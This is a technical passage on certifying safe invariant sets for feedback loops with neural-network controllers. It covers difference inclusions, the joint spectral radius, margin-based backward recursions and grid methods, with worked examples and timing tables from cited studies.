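If 𝒜 is stable in the sense defined below and the inclusion's minimal RPI set R lies inside D, then R contains every minimal RPI set T of the loop in D. A trajectory in T is also a trajectory of the inclusion, so it approaches R. Since T and R are both closed and bounded, they must share a point. Their intersection is RPI for the loop, so it must equal T because T is minimal. Therefore T lies inside R.

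### Finding the matrices

For a ReLU loop, A(x) can be the average of the region matrices along the segment from 0 to x, with each matrix weighted by the fraction of the segment in its region. The offsets cancel because f is continuous. The convex hull of all the region matrices contains every such average, so it is always a valid family, though often larger than necessary.

The same idea works when the network or plant is not piecewise affine, as with tanh networks. Harapanahalli and Coogan, working in continuous time, note that bounds on the Jacobian give such an enclosure by the mean value theorem. They use a less conservative version, the mixed Jacobian, which changes the variables one at a time, so some derivatives need bounds over only part of the box.

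If the plant is x+ = Ax + Bu + w, only the network needs enclosing. Writing its output as K(x)x gives the family of closed-loop matrices A + BK, where K ranges over the possible network gains. This form preserves the cancellation between the plant term Ax and the control term BKx.

### The stability the family needs

A bounded minimal set is guaranteed if the products of matrices from 𝒜 shrink geometrically, whatever their order. For a finite family, this holds exactly when the joint spectral radius is below one. Rota and Strang introduced this number in 1960:

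ρ(𝒜) = lim max ‖Aₖ ⋯ A₂A₁‖^(1/k) as k → ∞,

where the maximum is over all choices of k matrices from the family. It is the worst long-run growth factor per step. Wang and Axehill note that if 𝒜 is the convex hull of finitely many vertex matrices, it is enough to check the vertices.

For a single matrix, ρ is the largest magnitude of an eigenvalue. For several matrices, small eigenvalues are not enough. The earlier pair [[0, 2], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [2, 0]] has only zero eigenvalues but a joint spectral radius of 2. Dehghan, Ong and Chen, in *Characterization and computation of robust invariant sets for switching systems*, give a less extreme pair:

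A₁ = [[0.7, 1], [0, 0.2]] and A₂ = [[0.8, 0], [0.4, 0.6]].

No eigenvalue of A₁ or A₂ exceeds 0.8, but the product A₁A₂ has an eigenvalue of about 1.014, so alternating the two matrices makes some states grow by 1.4% every two steps. The system is stable if each matrix is used for at least two steps at a time. A neural loop may also stay in each region for several steps, but the inclusion allows a switch at every step, so the loop may be stable even though the inclusion is not.

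No algorithm can decide for every pair of matrices whether ρ ≤ 1, and according to *Polynomial Norms* (2017) it is unknown whether any algorithm can decide whether ρ < 1. In practice, one looks for an upper bound on ρ that is below 1. The simplest certificate is a common quadratic Lyapunov function, a single function xᵀPx that every vertex matrix decreases. Even a stable family may not have one. *Polynomial Norms* gives a stable pair for which its search failed with polynomials of degree 2 and 4 but succeeded with degree 6.

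Another option is to combine several quadratic functions. Ninite and Jungers (2026), in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates*, place one at each node of a graph whose edges are labelled with the matrices. For each edge, the function at the end node, evaluated after applying the matrix to a state, must be suitably smaller than the function at the start node, evaluated at the original state. If every sequence of matrices corresponds to a path in the graph, these conditions give an upper bound on ρ. Larger graphs tend to give tighter bounds but require more computation, so their algorithm splits only the nodes that limit the current bound. It outperformed existing methods on all the difficult instances they tested.

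### The saturating loop

The saturating loop has slopes 0.5 and 1.5. The inclusion with gains in [0.5, 1.5] is unstable and has no bounded RPI set, because a constant gain of 1.5 makes the state diverge.

The actual gain f(x)/x is smaller. It equals 0.5 up to |x| = 1 and 1.5 − 1/|x| beyond. At 1.6, for instance, the line from zero spends 62.5% of its length where the slope is 0.5 and 37.5% where it is 1.5, and the average is 0.875. If g is the largest gain on D, the inclusion's minimal set has half-width 0.2/(1 − g), provided g < 1:

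| D | Gain on D | Half-width of the inclusion's minimal set | Fits in D? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−3, 3] | 0.5 to 1.167 | unbounded | no |
| [−1.7, 1.7] | 0.5 to 0.912 | 2.267 | no |
| [−1.6, 1.6] | 0.5 to 0.875 | 1.6 | yes |
| [−1.25, 1.25] | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.667 | yes |
| [−0.667, 0.667] | 0.5 | 0.4 | yes |

On [−1.6, 1.6], the inclusion recovers the maximal set exactly, since 0.875 · 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.6. But its minimal set is also [−1.6, 1.6], four times as wide as the true one, because the inclusion allows a gain of 0.875 near zero, where the loop's gain is only 0.5.

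The remedy is to recompute the family on a smaller set. The interval [−1.25, 1.25] is RPI for the loop and gives a bound of 0.667. On [−0.667, 0.667], the only gain is 0.5, and the bound becomes 0.4, which is exact. Starting from [−1.59, 1.59] takes four rounds, but starting from [−1.6, 1.6] makes no progress.

The maximal set is more sensitive to the choice of D. If D is any wider than [−1.6, 1.6], the inclusion's minimal set no longer fits, and its maximal set is empty. A user who starts with D = X = [−3, 3] therefore gets no certificate and has to try smaller sets.

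In the two-equilibrium loop, the gain around zero is 1.5, so an inclusion centered there has no bounded RPI set, although all of [−3, 3] is safe. An inclusion centered at the equilibrium 2 works better. Its gain is 0.5 for x ≥ 1 and rises to 0.944 as x falls to 0.2. The interval [0.2, 3] is invariant under the loop, but the inclusion also allows the gain 0.944 at x = 3, which can move the state to 3.04. Shrinking D to [1/3, 3] lowers the largest gain to 0.9, and this interval is RPI for the inclusion. Together with its mirror image, it covers all of X except the states between −1/3 and 1/3.

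Some of this loss comes from using linear bounds. Fiacchini, Alamo and Camacho (2012), in *Invariant sets computation for convex difference inclusions systems*, instead allow a set of successors whose extent in every direction is a convex function of x. For the saturating loop, this set contains all values between 0.5x and f(x), plus the disturbance. Its farthest point from zero is the same as in the true loop, so the inclusion recovers both [−1.6, 1.6] and [−0.4, 0.4] without any choice of D. Fiacchini and colleagues note that linear inclusions are more conservative even for simple saturated systems. With either kind of inclusion, however, the maximal set is convex whenever the constraints are, so a single inclusion cannot recover a nonconvex M.

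### Minimal sets of an inclusion

The forward recursion for an inclusion starts from R₀ = {0}, and Rₖ₊₁ contains every Ax + w with A in 𝒜, x in Rₖ and w in W. Kouramas and colleagues extend the inflated truncated sum to this case. They assume a common quadratic Lyapunov function and a closed, bounded, convex W with the origin in its interior. If every product of s matrices from the family maps W into αW, with α < 1, then Rₛ/(1 − α) is RPI and contains the minimal set.

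To show that (1 − α)⁻¹Rₛ is RPI, let x be in Rₛ and w in W, and consider Ax + (1 − α)w. The oldest disturbance in Ax has passed through s matrices, so it contributes αv for some v in W. Since W is convex, αv + (1 − α)w is in W and can serve as the newest disturbance. The remaining terms have passed through at most s − 1 matrices, so Ax + (1 − α)w is in Rₛ. Dividing by 1 − α gives the claim.

For a convex hull of q matrices, checking the qˢ products of vertices is enough, but four vertices and s = 10 already give about a million products.

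Kouramas and colleagues also write Rₛ as a Minkowski sum with one term for each disturbance, and their algorithm computes this sum. The sum is too large in general, because it lets different disturbances pass through different matrices at the same step. Suppose the next x₁ is either 0.9x₂ or 0.5x₁, plus a disturbance, and the next x₂ is a disturbance alone, with both disturbances between −1 and 1. The minimal set reaches x₁ = 2, but the sum tends to 1 + 0.9 + 0.45 + … = 2.8. The inflated sum is still RPI, but the accuracy guarantee ε does not hold relative to the minimal set. The guarantee does hold if Rₛ is computed by the recursion instead.

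Their example has two states, and the gain on the first varies between −0.4 and 0. With disturbances up to 0.1, they used s = 6 for an accuracy of 0.01 and s = 14 for 0.00001. The minimal set extends to about 0.167 in the first state and 0.3 in the second.

The minimal set of an inclusion may be nonconvex even when W is convex, because each matrix produces its own piece. Dey and Bhasin (2024), in *Computation of Maximal Admissible Robust Positive Invariant Sets for Linear Systems*, therefore compute its convex hull by taking the hull at every step. A convex constraint set contains the hull exactly when it contains the minimal set, so the hull is enough to test whether the maximal set is nonempty.

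### The cost of the backward recursion

The inclusion avoids the unions of polytopes that the exact computation for ReLU loops produces. Wang and Axehill show that if D and X are polytopes and 𝒜 has finitely many vertices, each iterate is a single polytope that can be computed using only the vertex matrices. Each step shrinks the polytope by W and pulls every inequality back through each vertex matrix. If the family 𝒜 is stable and some RPI set lies strictly inside the constraints, their bound on the number of steps also applies.

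The difficulty is the number of inequalities. With q vertex matrices and m inequalities at the start, the three forms of the recursion store these numbers after k steps if the program never removes redundant ones:

| Form | Inequalities | q = 4, k = 5 | q = 2, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | m(qᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(q − 1) | 5,460 | 508 |
| Self-restricted | m(q + 1)ᵏ | 12,500 | 2,916 |
| Incremental | m(qᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(q − 1) | 5,460 | 508 |

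The self-restricted form grows fastest because it adds all the current inequalities again at every step, while the standard form adds only the original m. In both examples, X is the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, so m = 4. With four matrices and disturbances up to 0.025, the recursion stopped after five steps. M covered 80.9% of the square, and only 24 inequalities were necessary.

Removing redundant inequalities requires many linear programs, but it can pay for itself later. In the two-matrix example, which needed six steps, Wang and Axehill measured these times:

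| Form | Without removal | With removal at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.66 s | 0.44 s |
| Self-restricted | 22.05 s | 0.43 s |
| Incremental | 4.05 s | 5.32 s |

Removal helps the standard and self-restricted forms because each step starts from the previous inequalities, of which only 20 remained at the end. These two forms ran faster with removal in nine of 12 test cases, and the exceptions were recursions that stopped early. Removal slowed the incremental form in all 12 cases because that form builds its new constraints from all qᵏ⁺¹ sequences of matrices, however short the current list of inequalities is.

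In separate tests without removal, the number of matrices affected running time far more than the number of states. Increasing the states from two to ten raised the running time by 22% to 30%, while increasing the matrices from one to six multiplied it by 55 to 92. Wang and Axehill report that the incremental form was the fastest in all of these tests. That is hard to reconcile with the table above, where the standard form was faster without removal on a family also used in these tests.

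The number of vertex matrices for a neural loop depends on how one encloses the network. Using every region's matrix as a vertex is impractical for a network with thousands of regions. If the plant is linear with n states and one input, separate bounds on the n entries of the network's gain K give at most 2ⁿ vertices, or 16 for four states. Bounding every entry of the closed-loop matrix separately could give 65,536 vertices. Even with 16, a recursion that starts from a four-dimensional box would accumulate about nine million inequalities in five steps if redundant ones were not removed.

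## Forcing the recursion to stop with margins and grids

For the saturating loop on X = [−3, 3], the backward iterates approach M = [−1.6, 1.6] without reaching it, because the edge of M is an unstable equilibrium, and none of them is RPI. The recursion can also run forever for linear inclusions, and Wang and Axehill note that a nonempty maximal set alone does not guarantee that it stops. Two changes to the recursion guarantee that it stops for any loop with a bounded safe set, and both return an RPI set. One shrinks the target by a small margin at every step, and the other builds the iterates from a finite set of boxes.

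### Shrinking the target by a margin

Choose a margin e > 0, and let B be the box of all vectors whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The recursion with a margin is

R₀ = X, Rᵢ₊₁ = {x ∈ X : f(x) + W ⊆ Rᵢ ⊖ eB}.

This is the backward recursion for the larger disturbance set W + eB, so the iterates are nested as before. It stops at the first i for which

Rᵢ ⊖ eB ⊆ Rᵢ₊₁

and returns Rᵢ₊₁. For intervals [−r, r], the test asks whether successive half-widths differ by at most e.

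The returned set, Rᵢ₊₁, is RPI. If x is in Rᵢ₊₁, then f(x) + W lies in Rᵢ ⊖ eB by construction, and Rᵢ ⊖ eB lies in Rᵢ₊₁ by the test. So every successor of x is in Rᵢ₊₁.

The test must eventually succeed. If it fails at step i, some point yᵢ is in Rᵢ ⊖ eB but not in Rᵢ₊₁. If it also fails at a later step j, with a point yⱼ, the box yⱼ + eB lies in Rⱼ and hence in Rᵢ₊₁, so it cannot contain yᵢ. Therefore yᵢ and yⱼ differ by more than e in some coordinate. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart. If X is a box in n dimensions with sides of length L, the test fails at most ⌈L/e − 2⌉ⁿ times, where the brackets mean rounding up.

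In the saturating loop with e = 0.05, the recursion replaces each half-width r with (r + 0.75)/1.5. Starting from 3, the half-widths are 2.5, 2.167, 1.944, 1.796, 1.698, 1.632 and 1.588. The last two differ by 0.044, which is less than e, so the recursion stops after seven steps and returns [−1.588, 1.588]. From 1.588, the loop can reach at most 1.582. The general bound allows 118 failed tests here, but only six occurred.

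| Margin e | Steps | Half-width returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 1.556 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 1.588 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.596 |
| 0.001 | 17 | 1.599 |

After seventeen steps, the unaltered recursion gave a set that was not invariant, while the recursion with the margin gives a valid certificate.

Stopping at the first success gives a larger set. If the recursion with e = 0.05 continued, the half-width would fall toward 1.5, the value for disturbances up to 0.25.

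Neither proof uses linearity or continuity or requires exact iterates. A program may replace Rᵢ₊₁ with any simpler set inside it, for example one made of fewer polytopes, before running the test. The result is still RPI and the recursion still stops, though it may return a smaller set or an empty one.

### The linear theory and convexity

Rungger and Tabuada (2016), in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, introduced this recursion for linear plants with a free input. Their stopping test is Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₊₁ + eB. For a state x in Rᵢ₊₁ and a suitable input, the successors then satisfy

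Ax + Bu + W + eB ⊆ Rᵢ ⊆ Rᵢ₊₁ + eB

The B in Bu is the input matrix. Cancelling eB from both sides leaves Ax + Bu + W ⊆ Rᵢ₊₁, which is the claim.

The cancellation is valid when Rᵢ₊₁ is closed and convex. Rungger and Tabuada also allow nonconvex sets, for which cancellation can fail because adding eB fills narrow gaps. Take the ReLU loop x+ = 1.1 − 2.2|x| on X = [−1, 1], without disturbance and with e = 0.1. The first iterate consists of the states with |x| between 0.091 and 0.909. Adding eB fills the gap around zero and covers all of X, so their test succeeds at once. The returned set contains the state 0.5, but this state moves to 0 and then to 1.1, outside X. The test Rᵢ ⊖ eB ⊆ Rᵢ₊₁ correctly fails at the first step, and the recursion goes on to return the empty set after four steps.

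Their worked example is convex, so either test is sound. It has two states and a triangular safe set whose lowest edge is at x₂ = 26. The unaltered recursion raises that edge at every step, to 26.33, 26.44 and so on, approaching 26.5 without reaching it. With a margin of 0.1, the recursion stops after three steps with the edge at 26.72.

Older methods multiply the target by a factor λ < 1 instead of subtracting a margin. Rungger and Tabuada explain that these methods need a convex set around the origin that the system contracts. A margin is more flexible. In the two-equilibrium loop on X = [1, 3], multiplying X by 0.9 gives [0.9, 2.7], which is not inside X, while a margin of 0.1 gives [1.1, 2.9].

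Rungger and Tabuada also give an outer approximation, which is invariant only if one relaxes the state and input limits slightly. In the triangular example, a relaxation of 0.033 is enough after a few steps. The construction uses the extra input to steer small errors back to zero, so it does not apply to a network that is already trained.

### What a margin gives up

Let Mₑ be the maximal RPI set for the disturbance set W + eB. Every iterate contains Mₑ, so the returned set lies between Mₑ and M. If the returned set is empty, no safe set is robustly invariant under the larger disturbance set, but M may still be nonempty.

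For a controllable linear plant (one whose input can steer it to any state), the loss vanishes as e goes to zero. Rungger and Tabuada prove that a small enough margin preserves every robust control invariant set that satisfies the state and input limits with some fixed amount to spare. The spare input cancels the extra disturbance within n steps, where n is the number of state variables.

A fixed controller has no spare input, so the result depends on how much extra disturbance the loop itself tolerates. As e shrinks, the method recovers every state that would stay safe under slightly larger disturbances, but it can miss all the others. The saturating loop can tolerate disturbances up to |w| ≤ 0.5, and at that bound M is [−1, 1]. With e = 0.01, the sets in the recursion shrink past this interval and are empty after 17 steps. Shrinking e further does not generally help, because any increase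 in the disturbance bound makes M empty.

### Keeping boxes whose images stay inside

The grid method divides X into finitely many boxes and computes, for each box b, a set F(b) that contains f(b) + W. It deletes b if F(b) is not inside the union of the remaining boxes, and repeats this check until a full pass deletes nothing.

The union K of the remaining boxes is RPI, because every state in K belongs to some remaining box b, and all its successors lie in F(b) ⊆ K. If the process starts with N boxes, it ends within N + 1 rounds, since every round except the last deletes at least one box. The plant may be nonlinear and the network may use any activation function, as long as the program can enclose the image of a box.

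The method discards a whole box even when only part of it is unsafe. In the saturating loop with boxes of width 0.25, the best possible half-width is 1.5, the largest multiple of 0.25 below 1.6. The process reaches it after four rounds of deletions. Loose image bounds cause further losses. With boxes of width 1 and exact images, the process keeps [−1, 1]. If the program bounds 1.5x and −sat(x) separately, it encloses the successors of [0, 1] in [−1.2, 1.7] instead of [−0.2, 0.7], and eventually deletes every box. With boxes of width 0.5, both versions keep [−1.5, 1.5].

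In *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, Li and Liu (2016) work out when finer grids recover the lost states. Their systems have no disturbance and a controller that chooses among several modes, but the argument also works for a fixed loop with a disturbance. Suppose the enclosure of f over any box of width h is at most Lh wide, and let r = Lh. Then the grid result contains Mᵣ, the maximal RPI set for the disturbance set W + rB.

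To prove this, suppose the program still keeps every box that touches Mᵣ, and let b be one of these boxes, touching Mᵣ at x. Then F(b) lies in f(x) + W + rB, which lies in Mᵣ and therefore in the boxes still kept. So the program keeps b in this round, and by induction it keeps every box that touches Mᵣ in every round.

A finer grid thus has the same effect as a smaller margin. It recovers the states that have some slack but may never recover the rest. For example, Li and Liu's method returns the empty set for a pure rotation. The saturating loop with |w| ≤ 0.5 also gives an empty set if the grid comes from repeatedly halving [−3, 3]. For this loop, every nonempty closed RPI set in X has its farthest point at distance exactly 1 from zero, and repeated halving never puts a box edge there.

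Ordinary cases are more favorable. Li and Liu tested a curved loop with two states, no input and three equilibria. They split only undecided boxes, down to a chosen minimum width. With minimum widths of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.004, the certified sets covered 94.9%, 96.9% and 97.9% of the area of an outer approximation. The finest set therefore misses at most 2.1% of that area.

### Learned plants with a free input

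Two recent methods apply grids to neural networks, but in both, the network represents the plant and the input can be chosen freely. They therefore keep a box if a single input maps the whole box into the remaining boxes.

*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* uses a mixed-integer program to search for that input. The program propagates an interval for each neuron through the ReLU network. These intervals depend on the unknown input, so three binary variables per neuron record whether its interval is negative, straddles zero or is positive. Other binary variables keep the predicted box out of the deleted regions. If the solver finds no input, the method halves the box and tries again, until the box reaches the grid's smallest size.

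The test case is a car that must stay in its lane at 6 m/s. Its two states are the sideways positions of two points on the car, and a ReLU network with layers of 8 and 4 neurons predicts them from the steering angle. With steering of up to ±5° and 32 × 32 boxes, the process stopped at round 27, and it was guaranteed to stop by round 1,025. It called the solver 5,478 times, averaging 0.0765 seconds per call and taking about seven minutes in total. Halving the box width gave a larger invariant set but took 48 rounds. With steering of up to ±20°, the whole starting box was invariant.

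Ye and colleagues do without the solver. For each box of states, they bound every coordinate of the next state between two affine functions of the input. As the input changes, the predicted box moves and stretches, and whether it fits can change only when one of its faces crosses a grid line. Each crossing corresponds to a hyperplane in the input space. These hyperplanes divide the space into finitely many regions, so it is enough to test one input from each.

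A separate recursion also bounds the maximal set from outside. It marks a box as lost if, for every admissible input, the box's image falls outside X or into boxes already marked. The remaining boxes are undecided, and their total area shrinks as the grid becomes finer.

For the same lane-keeping task, with a separately trained network of the same size, Ye and colleagues report these times for the inner approximation:

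| Smallest boxes per side | Steering ±5° | Steering ±10° |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.35 s | 0.22 s |
| 128 | 0.91 s | 0.31 s |
| 512 | 1.49 s | 0.51 s |
| 1,024 | 3.81 s | 0.86 s |

The 0.35 seconds at 32 boxes per side is about a thousandth of the mixed-integer method's solver time. The computers differ, and Ye and colleagues process many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor, so not all of the speedup comes from the algorithm.

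In their larger example, a point moves through a turbulent flow in the plane, and the two inputs add to its velocity. A network with three layers of 256 tanh neurons represents the flow, and the exact region-by-region methods do not apply to it. Computing the inner approximation took 79.5 seconds with 1,024 boxes per side, 245.1 seconds with 2,048 and 2,056.3 seconds with 4,096.

Neither method includes a disturbance, and Ye and colleagues leave the robust case to future work. This matters even for the lane-keeping car, because the disturbance set W would have to cover a proven bound on the network's modeling error. In the mixed-integer study, the network's squared error stayed below 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ in tests against the vehicle equations it approximates. That corresponds to an error of about 1.1 cm, while the smallest boxes were 4.7 cm wide.

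### With a fixed controller and a disturbance

When a neural controller sets the input, there is no search over inputs, so the mixed-integer program and the hyperplanes are unnecessary. Each box b requires only one enclosure F(b) of its successors, which a network verifier such as CROWN can help compute.

The program can also compute each image F(b) just once, because the controller and the boxes are fixed. It lists the boxes each image touches, deletes every box whose image leaves X, and then keeps deleting boxes whose images touch a deleted box until no such boxes remain. With a free input, it may have to search again in later rounds, because the input that worked before may now lead into a deleted box.

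The enclosure also has to capture how the controller's input varies within a box, because this variation cancels part of the plant's expansion. In the saturating loop's plant, applying a single input to a whole box of width h spreads the successors over 1.5h, before any disturbance. The network computes a separate input for each state, which reduces the spread to 0.5h in the middle region.

The inner test keeps a box b only if the program can show that all of f(b) + W lies in the kept boxes. The outer test excludes b from M if a single disturbance w in W sends all of f(b) + w outside X or into excluded boxes, because then no state in b is safe forever. The program can try the corners of W as values of w, but a box that no corner excludes may still be unsafe.

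For the saturating loop, the harmful disturbance is 0.2 on the right and −0.2 on the left. With exact images, the two tests give these brackets:

| Box width | Boxes in X | Half-width proven safe | Half-width not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.125 | 48 | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| 0.0625 | 96 | 1.563 | 1.75 |
| 0.03125 | 192 | 1.594 | 1.688 |

The outer bound is weaker because a box can be ruled out only if a single disturbance pushes the whole box into the excluded region. A box that straddles the border of that region stays undecided, and the error carries over to the next box inward.

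### Growth with the number of states

A grid with K boxes per side has Kⁿ boxes for n states. With K = 1,024, this is about a million boxes for two states and 10¹² for four. All the grid examples above have at most two states. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* reports a similar problem with its own method, in which each mixed-integer program grows only linearly with the number of states and neurons, but the guaranteed limit on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states.

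Splitting only the undecided boxes can greatly reduce the running time in two dimensions. In the lane-keeping task with ±5° steering, going from 32 to 1,024 boxes per side multiplies the number of boxes in a full grid by 1,024, but the running time grew only 11-fold. In the flow example, however, the last doubling of K made the computation take 8.4 times as long, although a full grid would have only four times as many boxes. Even at best, a program has to resolve the boundary of M, which crosses roughly Kⁿ⁻¹ boxes, so halving the box width doubles the work for two states and multiplies it by eight for four.

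A disturbance adds to this computation. In the saturating loop with boxes of width 0.03125, the successors of one middle box spread over about 14 boxes, mostly because of the disturbance w. With four states and a similar spread in each, the image of one box would intersect about 38,000 boxes.

The margin method has an exponential worst case too. For a four-dimensional box with sides of length 6 and e = 0.05, the bound is 118⁴, or about 190 million, failed tests. But in the one-dimensional loop, cutting e from 0.05 to 0.001 added only ten steps. The greater difficulty in higher dimensions is the number of polytopes in each exact iterate. A linear difference inclusion avoids this if it encloses the loop tightly enough, and a margin then guarantees, without a grid, that the recursion stops.
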